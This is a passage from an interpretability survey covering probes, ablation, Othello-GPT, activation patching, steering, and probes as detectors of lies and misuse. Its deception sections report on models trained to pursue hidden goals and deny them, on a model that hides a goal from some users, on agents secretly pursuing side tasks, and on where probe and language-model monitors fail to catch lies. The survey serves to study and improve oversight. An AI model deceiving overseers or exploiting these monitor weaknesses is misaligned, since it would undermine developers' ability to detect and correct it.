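A probe can detect a property that plays no part in a network's output. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, using networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these networks only on sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still tell past from present tense in new sentences with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 80% to 83% for networks trained on the same number of ordinary pairs.

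Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which were pretrained on other text. With random initial vectors, accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 63%, still above chance. In a simpler test, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to compare the first letters of two strings, and inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, even though it was irrelevant to the task.

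*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) explains how a transformer can learn a feature that does not help predict the next token. Attention heads at later positions may read the feature, so training favors computing it in advance. The network also applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at one position tends to appear at others where it doesn't. Probing a single position can't distinguish these cases.

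### Removing the information

To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers can ablate the property itself instead of a neuron or head. If a probe has found the direction w, this formula projects it out of an activation vector h:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

If h is (2, 1) and w is (1, 1), then w · h is 3 and ‖w‖² is 2, so h′ = (2, 1) − 1.5 × (1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5). The dot product of h′ with w is zero for any h, so this probe can get no information from h′.

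After one probe's direction is removed, a new probe may still find the property along another. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a linear probe, projects out its directions, trains another probe on what remains, and repeats this until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common label. LEACE, a 2023 method, calculates what to remove directly from a formula. Both methods target what linear probes can read, so later layers might still recover the property nonlinearly.

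Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to remove six linguistic properties from BERT's last layer. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word, compared with 94% before the removal. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
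|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could predict where phrases start and end far better than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time, but removing this information did not harm the network's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use the information a probe finds.

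The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 of them destroys nearly everything, and removing dimensions at random was almost as harmful. When Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the true labels back and retrained its output stage, word accuracy recovered to at least 92% for the other five properties but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal had evidently destroyed other information too.

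The harmless removals are also limited evidence that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries. It may use them in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last, and the words in this test were visible in the input. When BERT had to fill in hidden words, removing information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

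Removing information from a network shows whether the network needs it. A more specific test is to change the information and check whether the output changes to match. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with a small transformer, Othello-GPT. In the board game Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must enclose at least one of the opponent's discs, and any enclosed discs change colour. The researchers trained the model only on lists of moves from 20 million random games, without giving it the board or the rules.

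The trained model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Li and colleagues also trained a version on data that left out every game beginning with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the full range of games was 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the performance.

They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong 1.7% of the time on the network's best layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

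To test whether the model used this board, the researchers adjusted the activations step by step until the probe reported a different colour for one square. They repeated the edit in each of the following layers, because those layers also draw on unedited information from earlier in the move sequence. They then compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's N highest-scoring moves, and counted as errors the moves that appeared in only one of the two lists. The model averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that legal play cannot produce, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Such boards were absent from the training data, so this is strong evidence that the model computes legal moves from some representation of the board.

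### Mine and yours

The linear probes' failure seemed to show that the model represents the board nonlinearly. It also allowed the objection, raised in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the nonlinear probe might have computed the board itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found a simpler explanation in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The model records whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, but the earlier probes were trained to predict its colour.

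If the model stores +1 for the current player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, a black disc is +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. A linear probe can't use this number to separate black from white, but a nonlinear probe can by combining it with information about whose turn it is.

Nanda and colleagues' linear probes predicted "mine", "yours" or "empty" with up to 99.6% accuracy, compared with at most 75.0% for "black", "white" or "empty". They could edit the network's representation of the board by adding a probe's direction to the residual stream in each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left an average of 0.10 errors, about as few as with the more complicated method, and erasing a disc left 0.02.

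A probe's failure is weak evidence that a network lacks some information, because researchers may have chosen the wrong categories for the probe to predict. They also need to compare a successful probe with a baseline, since most of an Othello board may be predictable without tracking which discs change colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared board probes with predictions from simple summaries of the moves, including a board on which no disc changes colour. The evidence that the model represents the real board was strongest when discs were labelled "mine" and "yours".

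### What the model does with its board

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, Othello-GPT sometimes computed the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board state, and that this became more common towards the end. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves when few squares are empty. Editing the model's internal representation of the board still changed its moves in late positions, so it seems to use both the board state and simpler rules.

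Many of the model's neurons follow simple rules. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe a neuron from earlier research that changes the recorded owner of B4, C4 and D4 if a player has just taken A4 and discs occupy B4 and C4. They fitted each neuron with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. The tree accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer.

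They then ablated the neurons that, according to the trees, detect one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, this cut the move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions with that pattern, but in only 0.8% of positions where a different pattern made the same move legal. The difference supports the trees' descriptions. In most positions with the pattern, though, the probability did not fall that far, so other parts of the model must also contribute.

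Rofin and colleagues found that probes on Othello-GPT are less accurate for squares that don't affect the next legal moves. Training for the immediate prediction had improved the model's representation of only the squares that affect those moves. The model still represents the other squares better than chance because they may matter for later predictions and because it uses the same weights throughout the game.

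In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models and concluded that, in most of them, the board a probe finds has no causal role in the next move. They tried to force illegal moves by playing whichever legal move made the probe's board most inaccurate, but this often worked poorly. In the models with the largest training sets, 81% to 98% of the illegal moves it produced were also illegal on the probe's board.

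However, Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, while the successful edits in Othello-GPT began in the middle of the network. A chess model might use its representation of the board in earlier layers and only carry a copy of it to the last layer.

### Edits that work through an unused pathway

An edit can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied activation patching along a single direction v of length 1:

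patched = b + (v · a − v · b) v

Suppose a component's activation has two entries. The first is 2 on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and 0 on one about the Colosseum, but it has no effect on later layers. The second would promote "Paris", but it is 0 on both prompts. Copying the whole Eiffel Tower activation, (2, 0), into the Colosseum run therefore doesn't change the output. Copying only the part along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71) gives (1, 1), which activates the second entry and moves the model towards "Paris". An experimenter might conclude that the model stores the landmark's location along v, although it normally uses neither entry.

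Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have the desired effect on the output. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching along this direction in an MLP layer reduced the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. MLP layers have a lot of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, each one turns 3,072 activations into a vector with 768 entries, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the residual stream.

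In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

The toy example shows why the definition is open to dispute. The vector (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have opposite effects on "Paris". We could therefore say that the component carries two real signals that cancel, and that patching along v changes only one. Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible, but find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain pairs that cancel perfectly.

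Comparing an edit with a patch of the whole component is a useful check, but it can't establish on its own whether a direction is genuine. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a direction Makelov and colleagues regard as genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole state. They had supported that direction with further experiments on how the model uses it. The size of the edit doesn't reveal an illusion either, because it never exceeds the natural difference between the two activations. In the example, the edit has length 1.41 and the difference has length 2.

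### When steering along a probe direction works

Researchers often steer a model by adding a probe's direction to its activations, as Nanda and colleagues did with the Othello board. But the direction that best detects a property may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose a property adds 1 to the first entry of the activation when present and subtracts 1 when absent, and random noise adds the same amount to both entries. A probe along (1, −1) subtracts the second entry from the first, which removes the noise, so the probe detects the property perfectly. But steering along (1, −1) would also lower the second entry, which does not depend on the property. Steering along the difference between the average activations with and without the property, (2, 0), would change only the first entry.

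*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* tested a range of directions between these two extremes in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, comparing their steering effects at strengths that disturbed predictions on unrelated text equally. The best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference in averages scored 0.60 to 0.89. But for truthfulness, the best probe's direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in averages. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them did 27% to 56% better. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the same texts were used for both probing and steering.

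Probes steer better when restricted to directions that affect later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) trained probes this way, and they often steered about as well as the difference in averages. Their median accuracy at detecting concepts was 90.4%, compared with 93.8% for ordinary probes, so the ordinary probes gained a little accuracy from directions that barely affect the output.

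The difference in averages isn't always the better choice. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B handles conflicting instructions. A direction based on averages separated the cases best, but steering along it raised the study's compliance score only from 0.132 to 0.156. Steering along the mean of four probes, each trained on a different kind of conflict, raised it to 0.530. These scores can mislead if nobody reads the output. Steering with another probe at one setting scored 0.276 before the researchers excluded broken text, but 98.3% of the replies were repetition loops.

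Accurate detection still helps somewhat in predicting where steering will work. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that steering tends to be more effective when the activations with and without a property are further apart. The effect of steering can also be specific to the learned direction. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), reversing the steering along a direction for correct answers changed Qwen2-7B's results by 9.1 percentage points, while random and perpendicular directions changed them by less than 1 point.

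Even successful steering along a direction doesn't show that the model depends on that direction alone. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding one direction reliably changed the language a model writes in, but removing the direction did not completely erase the language's identity. Steering can also fail along a direction the model appears to use. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that erasing a direction associated with medical errors lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, which suggests that the model used it, but adding a fixed amount of the direction did not correct the errors.

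## Probes as detectors of false statements, deception and misuse

A probe that could read from a model's activations whether a statement is true might catch the model lying, even about matters that nobody has checked. But training such a probe normally requires statements labelled true or false, and people can label only what they already know. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to train one without labels by relying on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to the same question.

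### Searching for truth without labels

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It runs both through the model, and a linear probe gives each text a probability of being true, p(yes) and p(no). Training adjusts the probe to minimise

loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + [the smaller of p(yes) and p(no)]²

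averaged over all the questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises hedging, since a probe that always answered 0.5 would otherwise have a perfect score. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Before training, CCS also subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, and does the same for the "No" texts. Without this step, a probe could reach zero loss just by detecting the last word.

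Across ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. A prompt that began with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Reversing every answer barely changes the CCS loss, so choosing between the two readings requires a little outside information. Burns and colleagues reported the more accurate one.

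Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal. Such a probe sets p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 for every question that mentions an animal, and does the opposite for the rest. Its loss is zero because the two probabilities are always 0 or 1 and add up to 1, even though neither depends on the correct answer.

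The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether training finds them. They asked Chinchilla whether film reviews were positive and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the probes instead identified the added word perfectly. When the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned to predict her opinion. Taking the direction along which the paired activations differ most works about 97% to 98% as well as CCS, which suggests that CCS's performance comes mostly from the pairs and little from the logical rule. Truth may often be the most prominent difference between the two texts in a pair, but researchers need to check that it is.

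### When the kind of lie changes

Labels don't fully solve this problem, because a labelled dataset usually contains other patterns that match the labels. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, report that Levinstein and Herrmann found truth probes that had learned to detect negation, and that Marks and Tegmark found ones that had learned to detect how probable a text was. If most of the false statements in the training data contain "not", a probe can do well by detecting "not". On a dataset where the true statements contain it, that probe will do worse than guessing.

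Some differences between training and test data do little to reduce a probe's accuracy. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies in English, and the probe separated lies from honest answers perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. It is harder for a probe to detect a different kind of lie from the ones it was trained on.

Researchers usually train deception probes on pairs in which a model produces the same statement twice, once after being told to be honest and once after being told to deceive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used such pairs in *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025). In one of their tests, a model playing a trading bot acts on an inside tip and then has to tell its boss whether it had one. They noticed that a probe can respond to scenarios that involve deception even when the model itself is not being deceptive.

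Later in 2025, Liars' Bench collected 72,863 lies and honest replies written by four open models. It counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the answer the model consistently gives when nothing pushes it to lie. On most of the seven datasets, probes trained on instruction pairs were close to chance at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary replies. The hardest dataset consists mainly of false denials, in which the model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question although earlier tests showed that it does. The benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, meaning it ranked a random lie above a random honest reply only 12% of the time. A probe from the model's middle layer ranked the lies well but still flagged none of them at the 1% threshold.

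High scores on this dataset can mislead too. Al Zami and colleagues found that checking whether a reply denies knowledge, without reading any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. They therefore compared only replies that were exactly "I do not know the answer." In this comparison, directions based on role-playing honest and deceptive characters did no better than random directions on Llama. They built another direction from 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, with the same scripted denial after each. It separated the lies from identical honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. When thresholds allowed false alarms on 1% of each dataset's honest replies, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model.

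Training a separate probe for each type of deception hasn't resolved this. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the probe trained for a given type was among the three best at detecting that type in only 8 of 16 cases. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) compared seven kinds of probe and found that the types of lie in the training data made a substantial difference, while more complex probes helped only in some cases. Probes on the latents of sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split activations into cleaner features, did about as well as probes on ordinary activations.

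### What the labels mean

Testing a deception detector well requires good examples of deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that researchers have good examples of strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only a reflex. The trading bot may be following an instruction to play a part. In another common test, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent who hides a security breach from the president, and its reply read like fiction, with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice. Prompts can also change what a model treats as true. When Gemini was told that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise, so its statements about its identity may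 not have been lies in any useful sense.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) narrowed the target to statements that the model represents as false, whatever the motive. Smith and colleagues had warned that this target has similar problems, since researchers still have to establish what the model represents as true. For the training data, Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the same transcript. They assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, many of which end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a "Yes" or "No". To score a new transcript, they add such a question and compare the probe's scores for the two answers, so that anything in the transcript that raises both scores equally cancels out.

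On two benchmarks in which an AI agent secretly pursues a second task, the best probes reached AUROCs of 0.987 and 0.980. The best language models that monitored the agents' actions, without seeing their reasoning, reached 0.977 and 0.976. Probe performance was still improving at the full training set size, so some earlier failures probably came from small, narrow datasets.

The harder test used eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. A denial from one of them can be word for word the same as an honest denial from another, so no monitor can tell from the text alone which is honest. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. A much simpler method asked the model whether it had been truthful and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913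 against the probe's 0.908. The result is better evidence that the models contain information about their truthfulness than that a probe is needed to extract it.

One of the eight models promotes a fictional cloud provider, but only to business customers. The probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials when the prompt described the user as a business customer, but only 2% of its denials when the prompt described a user on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal when it serves free-tier users. If so, the probe read the activations correctly, but the developers would still have missed the goal.

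### Rare events and false alarms

When deception is rare, a probe's false alarms can far outnumber its real ones. If 100 replies in a million are deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of them and flags 1% of honest replies raises 10,094 alarms, of which only 95 are real. AUROC doesn't depend on how rare deceptive replies are, so a probe can have a high AUROC and still raise mostly false alarms.

A second, more careful check helps a lot. If it keeps 95% of the real alarms and dismisses 99% of the false ones, about 90 real and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half are real. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Both probe systems that leading AI companies described in January 2026 use two such stages, though they look for misuse by users rather than lies by the model.

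### Probes in deployed systems

A probe takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model as a monitor would take about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

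Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of them on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens as well:

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
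| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Highest-scoring tokens only | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Best window of ten tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as monitor | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |

The overall error covers nine test sets and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

The linear probe fails because it averages the scores of all tokens. If a harmful request of 100 tokens scores +10 per token and the other 899,900 tokens score −1, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Using only the highest-scoring tokens finds the request, but in such a long text a few harmless tokens may also score high by chance. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest window, so a single high-scoring harmless token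 matters less. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, with an overall error of 2.38%, but required 22 times the resources for training.

The language models were slightly more accurate than the selected probe but cost more than 10,000 times as much to run. In the best arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower error than either alone, although the error bars overlap. The selected probe still missed 42% of the deliberately disguised attacks produced by automated testing, and Flash missed 21%.

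Cunningham and colleagues describe an Anthropic system that guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe runs while the model is writing, so it has to assess a reply before it is complete. This makes training awkward, because each label applies to a whole exchange and a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly. The training loss therefore averages the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gives most weight to the places where the average indicates harm most strongly. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the final decision combines the two scores.

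In a month of trials on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. The system needed 3.5% as much computation as Anthropic's previous one. In roughly 1,700 hours of attempts to defeat it, testers found one serious weakness and no method that worked on all eight target questions. The probe's mistakes overlapped less with those of the Haiku classifier than another text classifier's did, which is what a two-stage system needs. The trial on real traffic doesn't show how many refusals would have been mistaken or how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

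### Turning activations into sentences

A probe can only answer the question that its training labels pose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to get an answer without a question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two models that start as copies of the one under study. The verbaliser turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor R tries to recover the activation from that text alone:

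loss = ‖h − R(z)‖²

Both models first train on summaries of the text that led to each activation. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for texts that allow the activation to be reconstructed more accurately. The trained NLAs for three Claude models accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

The descriptions have helped explain odd behaviour. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. This led the researchers to training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose replies were still in the original language. In another test, researchers trained a model to exploit the known flaws of a scoring system, and AI agents had to find out why it behaved strangely. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without seeing the training data,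 whereas sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

NLAs also suggested that Opus 4.6 often represents that it is being tested when its output doesn't mention this. Because this can't be checked directly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measurement changed as expected. It rose when they steered the model towards representing a test, and fell or stayed level when they made the test prompts more realistic. They treat it as a relative measure, useful for comparing tests but not for determining how strongly the model represents being tested.

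### Checking the sentences

Many of an NLA's statements concern the text the model has just read, so they are easy to check. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked such statements from four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. The text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. For example, one passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained "Kristopher Ellis" and two other names. Yet a language model that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. The descriptions seem to get the subject right and invent the details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues likewise found that claims about themes were more reliable than specific ones. They also found that claims were more reliable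 when they recurred at several positions in the text.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the verbaliser and reconstructor train together. If the verbaliser wrote "Paris" for every activation about Rome and "Rome" for every activation about Paris, the reconstructor would learn the swap and recover each activation perfectly from a false description. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general point that a text can contain enough to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

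Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested claims one at a time by replacing each with a false alternative and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. For one released NLA, the reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of specific claims. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher, but a good overall score is still weak evidence for any single claim. In small artificial settings where the right description was known, Dingeto also found private codes like the swap between Rome and Paris in all five standard training runs. A separately trained reconstructor exposed these codes because it had never learned them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of such codes in their own NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected reconstruction.

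Intervening on the model is another way to check the NLA's descriptions. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended its next line with "mouse" or "house".

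Dingeto proposes using probes to check the sentences an NLA produces. During training, extra linear classifiers train the model to keep chosen facts readable from its activations, and a new probe can later test an NLA's claims about those facts. In a small Pythia model, this probe separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. But the method covers only facts chosen in advance, and NLAs are most useful when nobody knows what to look for.

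## Testing explanations on networks that can be fully checked

Indirect scores for judging explanations can be high for the wrong reasons. For example, sparse autoencoders score about as well on random networks as on trained ones. An explanation can also match a network's behaviour while describing the wrong computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example from a toy network that computes logical functions. Cross-layer transcoders, a tool for tracing circuits, can represent a computation of several successive steps as a sum of one-step computations. The researchers could recognise the mistake because they knew how the toy network worked.

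### A microprocessor as a test case

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, and used a simulation that gives the state of all 3,510 transistors at every moment. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The correct explanation, already known, is that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using an arithmetic unit and a few small stores called registers.

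Removing a single transistor, the equivalent of ablation, made no difference in 1,565 cases and stopped all three games from starting in 1,560. Some of the other transistors were needed for only one game. A researcher might call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", but it performs a simple operation, such as part of an addition, that is not specific to Donkey Kong.

Recording the chip's activity was misleading too. Some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, but none of the five that Jonas and Kording show was directly related to it. Testing whether activity in one region predicted activity in another correctly showed that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but in one game it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Compressing all the activity into six components recovered two real parts of the mechanism,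 the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. No method recovered the cycle of fetching, decoding and executing instructions.

The games made the test harder than necessary because each one uses so many of the chip's functions. Jonas and Kording think removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Interpretability researchers can come closer to isolating one operation by comparing prompts that differ in one word. But they can still make the Donkey Kong mistake of assuming that an attention head needed for only one of their tasks is specialised for that task.

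### Transformers with a known circuit

Tracr (Lindner et al., 2023) compiles a program written in a simple language called RASP into the weights of a transformer, so the program is the correct explanation of the network. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that these weights are interpretable because a compiler wrote them. A method that works on them may therefore fail on trained weights. InterpBench (2024) is more realistic because its transformers are trained to implement circuits chosen in advance.

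Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a network of this kind on the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John", and included it in a benchmark that ranks interpretability methods. They measured how well each method ranked the true connections above the others, using AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. For ordinary models, whose true circuits are unknown, they measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes and computed

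distance = ∫ |1 − f(k)| dk

where f(k) is the faithfulness of a circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, and k runs from 0 to 1. A distance near 0 means that even small circuits behave like the full model. These are some of the results for choosing between names:

| Method | Known circuit (AUROC) | GPT-2 small (distance) | Qwen2.5 0.5B (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
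| Patching each connection separately | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| With integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| With integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every connection at once. Integrated gradients improve the estimate by averaging gradients over several steps between two inputs or activations. The version that takes steps between inputs did best on average across the benchmark. A learned mask is a set of switches trained to turn off as many connections as possible without changing the model's behaviour. Information flow routes keep a connection if one component's output resembles the next one's input, without intervening on the model.

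Patching each connection separately did best on GPT-2 small but worse than random choice on the known circuit, although it measures exactly what attribution patching only estimates. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: the method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Information flow routes scored well on the known circuit and poorly elsewhere. The columns show that a method's success on one network is a poor guide to its success on another, but because they cover different networks, they don't prove that faithfulness scores are misleading.

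The benchmark also tests whether methods can find a particular variable in a model's activations, such as the carried 1 in addition. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47, so copying it from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search, which uses trained directions, did best overall. Sparse autoencoder latents did no better than the raw entries of the activation vector. Averaged over layers, copying the position of the right answer on multiple-choice science questions had the expected effect in Gemma-2 2B 76% of the time with trained directions, 63% with raw entries and 54% with latents.

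For the carry in Llama 3.1 8B, trained directions worked only 54% of the time on average and 65% in the best layer. Either the method failed to find the carry or the model does not add by carrying. We can't tell which from a benchmark unless someone knows the model's algorithm. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a later competition improved on the benchmark's methods. For circuits, combining several methods and dropping components with unstable effects helped.

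### Addition on a circle

Researchers can also train a small network without choosing its circuit, work out what it learned, and check that explanation on every possible input. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* for the modular addition network mentioned earlier. Their one-layer transformer has 512 neurons, adds two numbers from 0 to 112, and gives the remainder after division by 113. There are only 12,769 possible pairs, and they trained it on 30% of them.

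The network treats each number a as an angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the remainder. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, so its attention and MLP layers have to combine them using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

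sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The output weights then score every possible answer c using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

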